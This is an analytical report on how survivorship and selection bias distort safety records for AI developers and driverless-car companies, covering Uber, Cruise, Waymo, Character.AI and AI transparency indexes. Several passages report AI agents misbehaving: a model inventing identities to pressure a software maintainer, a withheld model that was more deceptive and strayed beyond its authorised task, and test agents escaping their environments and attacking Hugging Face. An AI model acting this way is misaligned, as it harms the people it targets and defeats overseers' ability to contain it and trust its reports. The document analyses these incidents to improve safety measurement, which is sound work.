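The security company Manifold Security lists incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list had 59 entries from July 2025 to September 2026, with a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure. If every hidden incident had the same chance of becoming public on any given day, that median would mean that about 27 percent of a year's incidents were still unknown when the year ended.

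The true median delay is probably longer, because the list contains only incidents already disclosed. Manifold's count ran to 30 October 2026, so an incident from 1 September was included only if it was disclosed within 59 days. A fair comparison would use incidents from at least a year earlier and treat the most recent months of every developer's record as incomplete.

Only 24 percent of the entries fully explained the cause, and only 12 percent gave the exact model and version. As a result, outsiders often cannot tell whether two incidents had the same origin, which makes it hard to check the assumption that incidents are independent.

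OpenAI reviewed its agents' past behaviour and found that they had used American government websites in unexpected ways. A company that has closed has no staff to run such a review. Governments and outside researchers can still find its incidents, but they have less reason to look, so its public record may stay clean permanently. That would make surviving developers look worse by comparison.

### Incident counts and rates

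Surviving developers also have more incidents because more people use their models. Suppose one developer has 20 known incidents in 10 billion conversations, or 2 per billion, and a small rival has none in 10 million. By the rule of three, the rival's clean record is compatible with a rate of up to 300 incidents per billion, while the upper limit for the large developer is about 2.9. The large developer has much stronger evidence of safety, though it would look worse in a list of incidents.

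The number of known incidents also depends on how closely a developer is scrutinized. If two developers each cause ten incidents per billion conversations, but researchers and journalists find 80 percent of the larger one's incidents and 20 percent of the smaller one's, the larger developer will appear to have four times the incident rate. Dividing by use does not correct this error, because the undiscovered incidents are missing from the numerator.

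The right measure of use also depends on the harm. The number of conversations is a sensible measure for false medical advice, but it would be useless for most of the incidents from 2026, which happened while developers or their suppliers were training and testing models. In one case reported by the Associated Press, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Calculating a rate for such incidents would require the number of test runs or the hours agents spent working with internet access. A developer that tests more can have more of these accidents even if each test is safer, while one that hardly tests will have few.

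### Models that developers withhold

In September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had not quite met the company's standards for staying within its authorised task and for describing its work to users. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than the one before it.

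OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a record based on released models omits it. If OpenAI's next release is more honest, a chart of its published models may show steady improvement, even though the company trained a more deceptive model in between. OpenAI also gets no credit for holding the model back, and in the record it looks the same as a company that ran no tests and happened to have nothing go wrong.

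This selection effect can be large. Suppose a developer trains ten models, three of them dangerous, and its tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous ones. On average it releases 7 safe models and 0.6 dangerous ones, so about 8 percent of its released models are dangerous, compared with 30 percent of those it trained. The 8 percent matters most to customers, while the 30 percent is more relevant to people worried about what happens inside the company.

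Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm without ever becoming part of a public product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were test models. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld bad test results. They want independent auditors to examine companies' internal systems and decisions as well as released models. An auditor with that access could list every large model a developer trained and record why any were withheld.

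Outsiders learned of the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from a Wall Street Journal report, which OpenAI confirmed. They cannot count withheld models that were never reported, so this one case does not show whether such decisions are common.

### Whether accident-free releases make companies careless

A clean record may also affect the risk itself. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which an organisation breaks a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and people gradually come to see the violation as normal. She developed the idea from the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA's engineers had seen for years that seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were eroding, but managers took each safe return as further evidence that the damage was acceptable. They were reassured by evidence similar to the damage on returning aircraft that Wald had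 used to estimate how dangerous a hit was.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process. In their account, each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. Competition adds to the pressure, safety staff's concerns may not reach decision-makers, and companies largely check their own work.

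The absence of disaster is evidence of safety, so calling that inference logically invalid is too strong. But after twenty clean releases, the risk of disaster could still be as high as about 14 percent per release (the 95 percent upper confidence limit), and the record is weaker evidence about the next model if that model is much more capable than the earlier ones. A company makes a mistake when it relaxes its precautions more than the evidence justifies.

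The historical support comes from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. All three cases ended in disaster, so this sample has the opposite bias to a sample of survivors. Other organisations may have tolerated similar violations for decades without an accident, and investigators would seldom have studied them. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the process in all five industries it covered, including aviation and healthcare. But the review examined research that applied this concept, so it is weak evidence of how common the process is.

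OpenAI's behaviour before the Hugging Face breach partly fits the theory. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Dismissing such signs because earlier escapes had done no damage would be normalisation of deviance, but poor monitoring is a simpler explanation for any that staff never noticed. OpenAI's decisions to pause some training and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that it became more cautious after the incidents were made public, but they do not show that it had become less cautious during the quiet period before.

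Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no proof, and propose comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings, whereas if deviance is becoming normal, the rules should loosen after competitors' moves. This test could show that policies are drifting, but not that clean records are the cause, because the race models predict the same loosening without a false sense of security.

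A better test would follow the same developers across releases and record how long they tested each model and how many known problems they accepted. If accident-free releases make a company less careful, testing should shrink as clean releases accumulate, even when competitive pressure stays the same. The test would also have to include developers that later exited, since those that relaxed the most may have had the accidents.

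## Developers that left after safety failures

The driverless car industry is the best place to look for developers that went out of business because of accidents. American operators have to report crashes to the government, injuries are usually obvious at once, and the cars can be compared with human drivers. At least two well-known programmes, Uber's and Cruise's, ended after serious accidents.

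### Uber

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel, according to a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*).

The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, changed the classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported the investigators' finding that Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber then made extensive changes and told the investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds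 before the impact.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, names this crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a driverless programme. But Uber was still running its programme in November 2019, 20 months after the crash, when the newspaper described the new software. It later sold the programme, and by then the cost of development could have influenced the decision as much as the death did.

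Herzberg's death is also missing from the data that researchers now use most. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of crashes involving automated cars only since 2021. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a highly automated car in the federal file from July 2021 to December 2024, partly because the file starts after the Uber crash that killed her.

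### Cruise

Cruise, the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors, estimated in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and 74 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

The estimate depended heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Cruise used 64.9 crashes per million miles, which researchers had derived from two fleets of leased cars. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, warn that the method may have counted some human crashes twice. They calculate 15.5 crashes per million miles from Uber's reports on its human drivers in San Francisco, though drivers may not report every crash. A rate 65 percent below Cruise's benchmark is 22.7 crashes per million miles, which is 46 percent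 above the rate calculated from Uber's reports.

On 10 August 2023, a California regulator allowed Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco. A week later, Cruise cars were in two serious crashes within hours of each other, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the company to halve its driverless fleet (Lee, 2023, *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*). In early October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further.

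The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver and could apply to get the suspended permits back. Within days of the suspension, it grounded all its driverless cars (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*).

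GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 and turned to automated driving for personal cars, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025).

Cruise's exit is much more closely linked to harm than Uber's, because the DMV stopped its driverless service about three weeks after the injury. But misrepresentation was one of the DMV's grounds for doing so, so Cruise might have kept its permits after the same crash if it had satisfied the DMV about its disclosures. GM also made the final decision to leave the following year, when it had to consider the cost of rebuilding the service.

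### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the main survivor, and the evidence on its safety is unusually good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appears to be the latest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, through January 2025. The human crash rates come from police reports and state mileage data for the same types of vehicle on the same types of road in the same places.

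Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 percent fewer such crashes in which an airbag opened (76 to 98). A summary by the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025), reports 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries overall and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

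Waymo has since published figures on its website that have not gone through peer review. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

Teoh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another method. They read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was only 35 percent lower.

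The injury rate is lower partly because nobody was inside the car in 31 of the 64 crashes. The evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on injuries. At the human rate in these areas, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a one in three chance of having none.

### The crash rate with and without Cruise

All of these results describe Waymo, and Teoh and colleagues warn that they may not apply to other companies. But people often use them as evidence about driverless cars in general, and for that purpose the absence of Cruise matters.

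In Chen and Shladover's data for San Francisco up to August 2023, Waymo had 14 crashes in 994,842 driverless miles, or 14.1 per million, and Cruise had 44 in 727,066 miles, or 60.5 per million. Their combined rate was 33.7, more than twice the 15.5 of Uber's human drivers, while Waymo's alone was slightly below the human rate. Leaving Cruise out therefore lowers the combined rate by about 19.6 crashes per million miles. The identity for survivorship bias gives the same difference when weighted by miles instead of developers: Cruise drove 42.2 percent of the miles and had 46.4 more crashes per million than Waymo, and 0.422 × 46.4 is about 19.6.

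Cruise's mileage in this calculation is probably too low. The company drove about two million driverless test miles in California in 2023, and had driven as many as five million miles in all cities by late October of that year, according to GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles in California in 2023* (2024). If it had driven 3.1 million miles in San Francisco during the period Chen and Shladover studied, its crash rate would have been the same as Waymo's. Chen and Shladover consider the samples too small for a firm conclusion.

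A second calculation uses only the more serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 39 percent of the 105 on record across companies. They could not calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish its miles by place and year. GM Authority reports five million miles, which gives a rate of 8.2 crashes per million miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Cruise | Both companies | Human drivers |
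|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes, San Francisco, to August 2023 | 14.1 | 60.5 | 33.7 | 15.5 (Uber) |
| Police-reportable crashes, all cities, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 8.2 | 1.91 | 4.06 |

On the second measure, driverless cars were 68 percent less likely to crash than human drivers when only Waymo is counted, and still 53 percent less likely when Cruise is included. Leaving out Cruise therefore exaggerates the advantage, and does so by more if Cruise drove fewer than five million miles, because its crash rate would then be higher.

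The combined rate weights each company by the miles it drove, and Waymo drove ten times as many as Cruise. A city deciding whether to admit an unfamiliar company may care more about the average company. Weighting the two companies equally gives 4.7 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate, while the combined rate is below it. Two companies are too few to predict how a third will do.

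That comparison also depends on which human crash rate an analyst uses. Waymo's website uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure towards the areas where its cars drive most and corrects for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Since 32 of Cruise's 41 crashes happened in San Francisco, these data do not show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on the same streets.

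Cruise was very likely more dangerous than Waymo. Waymo's worst full year in San Francisco was 2023, when it had 2.44 police-reportable crashes per million miles. With 32 crashes, Cruise would have needed to drive 13 million miles in the city to match that rate, but it reported only five million miles across all locations.

Cruise's exit also produced a composition effect. In 2023, Waymo had 16 police-reportable driverless crashes in about 9.1 million miles, and Cruise had 38. The combined rate was at least 3.8 per million miles, a minimum that assumes Cruise drove all of its five million miles that year. In 2024, with Cruise gone, the rate was 1.18. Waymo's own rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18, so if 3.8 is the starting point, adaptation accounts for about 0.6 of the 2.6-point drop and Cruise's exit for the other 2.1. Some of Waymo's improvement may come from driving more in easier places. The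 combined rate alone would suggest that driverless technology became three times as safe in a year.

Researchers can also accidentally exclude Cruise from their data. NHTSA's crash report form has a field for the type of operator a car had. Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, but Cruise always listed a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 gets 456 incidents, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including remote operators adds 120 incidents, all from companies other than Waymo.

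Jang avoids the need for the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Automated cars struck another vehicle only 0.12 times for each time they were struck. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.14, so the pattern isn't limited to that surviving company, though the confidence interval of 0 to 0.45 is wide. The method cannot show whether any company's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

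### Companies that hardly drove without a human

A record that includes Cruise still leaves out most of the companies that tested automated cars on public roads. According to the California DVM's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), 38 companies had permits in early 2024 to test in California with a safety driver, and six had permits to test without one. In the year to November 2023, 18 permit holders did no testing on the state's public roads, and four companies withdrew from the programme.

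Cruise drove 63 percent of that year's 3.27 million driverless test miles and Waymo drove 36 percent, Roy reported for Reuters. The other companies drove about 1 percent, or roughly 33,000 miles. Even if they had no crashes in that distance, their true crash rate could be as high as 92 per million miles by the rule of three. The driverless safety of all the companies that tested is therefore unknown, because most of them hardly drove without a human.

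A calculation for the full entry cohort would need each company's driverless miles by month and city. NHTSA does not collect mileage, and Chen and Shladover explain that California's DMV required it only during testing, so a company could stop reporting it to the DMV once commercial service began. Waymo has voluntarily published its own mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage from every operator, which would also preserve the data of companies that later leave.

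### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, is the clearest recent case of a language-model developer that failed after people accused its product of causing serious harm. Former Google employees Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021. Google hired them back in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026).

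Several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.AI's app. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle these cases in early 2026. Kentucky took legal action in January over similar harm to children, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Character.AI had banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025.

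Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The court papers emphasise business problems. According to Mint, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of the high cost of computing power and AI staff. It had about 12 million active users, so the monthly loss was around 70 cents per user.

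No public figure separates the legal costs from the rest. But unless they made up most of the monthly loss, which is unlikely given the explanation in the court papers, Character.AI would have lost money even without the lawsuits. The app's sale price supports this. On 2 December, the company announced that a new firm called Smirks and Pangs, backed by the investment fund Octave, would buy the app, the brand and the AI models. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* gives the cash price, and the company values the whole bid at more than $32 million. Although Character.AI had offered its assets free of existing legal claims as far as the law allowed, the best cash bid for the app equalled only about three months of losses.

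That price may understate what the business was worth before the crisis. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney had hired 66 of the 86 employees by the time of the auction, and that attorneys general from 41 states argued this had put other bidders at a disadvantage. The ban on teenagers, a safety measure, may also have reduced the audience, so some of the lost value could be an indirect cost of the alleged harm.

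Lawsuits can also close a developer by cutting off its funding. Character.AI was reportedly considering a sale or a new funding round in 2025, and investors would have had to estimate the cost of claims that no court had yet decided. Most plausibly, the company needed new money because it was unprofitable, and the legal claims made that money harder to raise. Testing this explanation would require knowing which investors declined and why.

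The sale was not yet final when Character.AI announced it. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the transactions around the end of the month, according to its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer says it will keep the app running, and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

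### Staff and technology without the record

Character.AI had lost its most valuable assets before the auction. Google had hired its founders and licensed its technology. Disney had hired most of the remaining staff, including the former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who became Disney's chief technology officer. Disney expected to pay the people it hired $180 million over three years, compared with the $20 million it offered for its own licence to the technology.

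The legal claims have mostly stayed with the bankrupt company, Character Technologies. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to transfer the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The separation is incomplete because Google was a party to the settlements with the families. The judge had also not approved the releases protecting Disney and the former employees from legal claims, but could rule on them later.

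Anyone who later rates AI developers by company name will probably not connect a closed developer's incidents to the rival that hired its team. If five developers have two serious incidents each, and one closes after a rival hires its whole team, the four survivors have eight incidents on record, still an average of two. If the incidents followed the team, the average would be 2.5, because the people and methods behind all ten incidents would now be at four companies.

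The average of 2.5 may not be a better estimate of underlying risk, because the staff may have opposed the decisions that caused the harm, or learned from them, and Disney may use the technology in a much safer product. But a rating should at least treat the old incidents as evidence about the new employer. Otherwise, the buyer in a licence-and-hire deal can acquire a developer's experience without the record of how the developer gained it.

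Cruise's record is easier to follow because NHTSA's order names both Cruise and GM, and GM filed its own report on each Cruise crash. These duplicates are useful for tracing the record to the surviving parent company, but researchers treat them as a nuisance and delete them.

### Which exits were removals for harm

Cruise is the best example of a developer that left because of harm. Its crash rate was probably worse than its main rival's, a regulator ended its driverless service soon after an injury, and its owner then closed the robotaxi business. Uber is a weaker example because it repaired its software and continued for well over a year. Character.AI was already in financial trouble, and the alleged harm probably hastened its end, but the evidence does not establish that it would otherwise have survived.

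These three cases cannot show how often harm removes a developer, because they are well known for having ended badly. A fairer count starts with the accidents. In Teoh and colleagues' data, four police-reportable crashes of driverless cars caused serious injury from 2021 to 2024, two involving Waymo cars and two involving Cruise cars. One of the two companies exited. One exit in four crashes is compatible with a removal rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to 81 percent. The driverless car was not necessarily at fault in these crashes, and Waymo's two were weaker evidence of danger than Cruise's because Waymo had driven ten times as far.

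Waymo has continued to operate despite later accidents. In 2026, the NTSB opened an investigation after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Unlike Cruise, Waymo has a long public record of miles driven and crashes against which to judge a single accident.

Developers of language models are probably forced out of the market for causing harm less often than driverless-car companies are. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending its permits, but Character.AI needed no such permit to offer a chatbot, and it kept its app open throughout the lawsuits and the bankruptcy. An injury on a public road also has a time, a place and an identifiable vehicle, but the families suing Character.AI had to argue that conversations with a chatbot had contributed to a death.

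## Measuring the effect when rated companies change

Researchers could compare crash rates with and without Cruise because the federal file still included Cruise's crashes after the company was gone. No such file exists for developers of language models. The best substitute is an index that grades companies repeatedly, because its old editions preserve the last scores of companies that have since dropped out.

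### Following everyone who started

The method comes from fund research. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked every mutual fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they kept calculating its return from the terms of the merger, so the fund did not vanish from their data. The same approach to AI developers takes five steps:

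1. Choose a start date and list every developer active on that date. If no full list exists, use all the companies in one edition of an index.
2. Keep every developer on the list, including those that later editions leave out.
3. Record why each one left: closure, sale, a licence-and-hire deal, a refusal to take part, or a change in the index's own rules.
4. Compare the leavers' last scores with the scores of the companies that stayed, using the same edition for both.
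5. Split the change in the published average into the effects of leaving, of changes among the stayers, and of joining.

For the split, let A₀ and A₁ be the published averages in the old and new editions, and S₀ and S₁ the averages of the stayers alone:

A₁ − A₀ = (S₀ − A₀) + (S₁ − S₀) + (A₁ − S₁)

The effect of leaving is S₀ − A₀. It equals the share of companies that left times the gap between stayers and leavers, so it is survivorship bias if every leaver exited the market. The stayers' own change is S₁ − S₀, and the effect of joining is A₁ − S₁.

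Fund data show why the reasons for leaving matter. Carhart and colleagues grouped the 725 funds that disappeared from their sample by how they had left. Liquidated funds had trailed other funds with the same objective by 0.45 percentage points a month, and merged funds had trailed by 0.19 points. Another 36 funds left involuntarily, perhaps because a database keeper dropped them, and these had beaten their peers by 0.03 points a month. An analyst who treated all 725 as failures would misjudge those 36.

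A single cohort also becomes less representative over time because it excludes new entrants. Carhart and colleagues found that 3.6 percent of funds disappeared each year, while Elton and colleagues, who followed a single cohort, found only 2.3 percent. Carhart and colleagues point out that every fund still present in such a cohort in a later year has already survived for some time. A study of only the AI developers of 2023 would similarly miss the early failures among companies founded in 2025, so a long study needs a new cohort every year or two.

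### The transparency index from 2024 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has had three editions, each scoring developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 37 in October 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported a rise to 57.9 in May 2024, and Wan and colleagues reported a fall to 40.7 in December 2025. Between the last two editions, nine companies stayed, five left and four joined.

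| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Stayed |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Stayed |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Stayed |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Stayed |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Stayed |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Stayed |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Stayed |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Stayed |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Stayed |
| BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry) | 85 | – | Left |
| Aleph Alpha | 75 | – | Left |
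| Microsoft | 62 | – | Left |
| Stability AI | 58 | – | Left |
| Adept | 33 | – | Left |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Joined |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Joined |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Joined |
| xAI | – | 14 | Joined |

Three of the 2024 scores are inferred (75 for Aleph Alpha, 62 for Microsoft and 58 for Stability AI). They are the only whole numbers that fit the averages and standard deviation that Bommasani and colleagues published. For 2025, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only 46 and 31 reproduce the published average.

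In the 2024 edition, all 14 companies averaged 57.9 and the nine that stayed averaged 55.3, so the departure of the other five lowered the average by 2.6 points. The average for the nine then fell by 6.1 points, to 49.2. The four newcomers averaged only 21.5, and including them lowered the overall average by another 8.5 points.

| Effect on the average | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
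| Leaving | about +2 | −2.6 |
| Change among stayers | about +19 | −6.1 |
| Joining | −0.3 | −8.5 |
| Total | +21 | −17.2 |

About half of the fall from 2024 to 2025 therefore came from four companies that the index had not scored before. Their low scores are informative about the industry, but they don't show whether those companies had become more or less open. Wan and colleagues recognise this problem and also separately compare the nine companies scored in both years, seven of which scored lower in 2025.

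By contrast, almost all of the change from 2023 to 2024 happened among companies that stayed in the index. The details depend on how an analyst defines a developer. In 2023 the index scored Hugging Face together with BigScience, a research collaboration, for a model called BLOOMZ. In 2024 it scored Hugging Face with a different collaboration, BigCode, and the software company ServiceNow for a model called StarCoder. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as one developer that gained 32 points. If an analyst instead treats it as one developer leaving and another joining, the stayers' gain drops from 19 points to about 17, the effect of leaving almost disappears, and joining adds about 3.5 points.

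### Leaving the index is not leaving the market

Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index but was still developing AI models. Stability AI, which also dropped out of the index, did not answer the researchers' request. Neither company dropped out because it had left the industry, so the −2.6-point change from departures does not measure survivorship bias.

To measure survivorship bias, an analyst has to remove only the companies that exited and keep those that left the ratings for other reasons. If Adept and Aleph Alpha are the exits, removing them from the 2024 edition raises its average by about 0.65 points, so the survivors would look slightly better than the full group. Removing all five companies that left the ratings lowered the average, because the other three had high scores.

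Even the sign of the smaller estimate could change, because the date of Aleph Alpha's exit depends on whether a study covers only large models. The average rises by 1.9 points if only Adept counts as an exit and falls by 1.3 points if only Aleph Alpha does.

The gap between the five companies that left the index and the nine that stayed could also be due to chance. The companies that left averaged 62.6 in 2024, 7.3 points above those that stayed. If the five had been chosen at random from the 14, the standard deviation of that gap would have been about 7.8 points, so a gap of 7.3 is no evidence that more open companies are more likely to leave the index.

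The two companies that left the index after the 2023 edition, Cohere and Inflection, had both declined to take part in the next one. Their 2023 scores must have averaged a little under 30, since the other eight companies averaged about 39. Cohere kept developing models. Inflection left the index shortly before it exited the market in March 2024, since Bommasani and colleagues sent invitations in December and January and collected the companies' reports in February. A company in difficulty may stop answering surveys before it closes, in which case its last score dates from a better time.

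The 2025 edition has its own survivorship rule. Wan and colleagues excluded developers that had not released a foundation model that year because they wanted to describe active companies. The rule suits that purpose, but a developer that gave up its models in 2024 could not count toward the 2025 average, however open or secretive it had been.

### Why the stayers' scores fell

The stayers' loss of 6.1 points can't be attributed to a change in behaviour alone, because the test changed too. Only 9 of the 100 indicators are identical in the 2024 and 2025 editions. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and altered, split or merged others to make the remaining 36. They also made the scoring stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the specific abilities it had worked on in the later stages of training.

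How the researchers gathered information also changed. All nine stayers wrote their own reports in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public sources, although Anthropic then commented at length. The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times lost only 1.9 points on average, but their results varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five lost an average of 12.

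Meta and Mistral together lost 66 points, while the average score of the remaining stayers rose by 1.6 points. The evidence that the industry became less open is therefore limited, because the average stayer's loss depends on two companies, although most of the others also lost points.

Some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues compared the companies' answers on topics that both editions covered and found that several had withdrawn information. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Mistral's case is less clear because the company changed its product as well as its disclosures. Its flagship model in 2024 had downloadable weights, but its flagship in 2025 did not.

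Rescoring the nine companies rated both times on only the nine unchanged indicators would give a better estimate of the change in behaviour. The companies' reports are public, so an outsider could do this. The result would be rough because there are only 81 answers to compare, but it would not depend on the new indicators.

### Companies that volunteer

An index can leave companies out from the start as well as lose them later. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues invited 19 developers to submit reports and scored only the 14 that agreed. The other five were 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI, and most of them were not leaving the market.

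In 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers to submit reports, and only seven agreed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the participation rate fell from 74 to 30 percent. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

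This time the researchers compiled reports themselves for six important companies that had refused to take part: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. These six averaged 25, while the seven volunteers averaged 54.1. If the index had kept its 2024 rule and scored only volunteers, its average would have fallen from 57.9 to 54.1, a drop of 3.8 points instead of 17.2. Most of the published decline therefore comes from scoring companies that had not volunteered.

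That decision made the index more representative, because companies that don't volunteer are probably less open. But part of the gap comes from who writes the report. A company writing its own can include facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators for which the information must already be public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others scored 3.5. On the full index, the others' average was less than half that of the companies that wrote their own, so the gap is much smaller where the method of reporting can't matter. The six indicators are mostly easy ones, and the test can't show exactly how much of the full gap is due to the method.

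The same effect raised the scores in 2024. For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the 2024 edition, companies wrote their own reports and published new facts, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those disclosures, the average would have been about 44. The gain reflects real disclosures, but the index partly caused the gain it measured.

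The average score still rises and then falls when only the six companies that appear in all three editions are counted. Their average was 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025, a pattern much like that of the published averages. Changes in membership cannot explain the pattern for these six, so the remaining possible explanations are the new indicators, the new method of reporting and the companies' own choices.

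### Who belongs in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute selects companies for its AI Safety Index by its own rules and does not need their consent, so a company cannot remove itself by refusing to take part. The 2026 edition grades all eight companies from the previous winter's edition, plus Mistral.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
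|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | No |

Two decisions about membership visibly lowered the average, which was 1.27. Mistral is the only company that meets the institute's requirement for a European member. Without Mistral, the average would be 1.39. DeepSeek was included because the institute granted it an extra edition. Without DeepSeek but with Mistral, the average would be 1.38. Without both companies, it would be 1.52, with no change in any company's safety practices.

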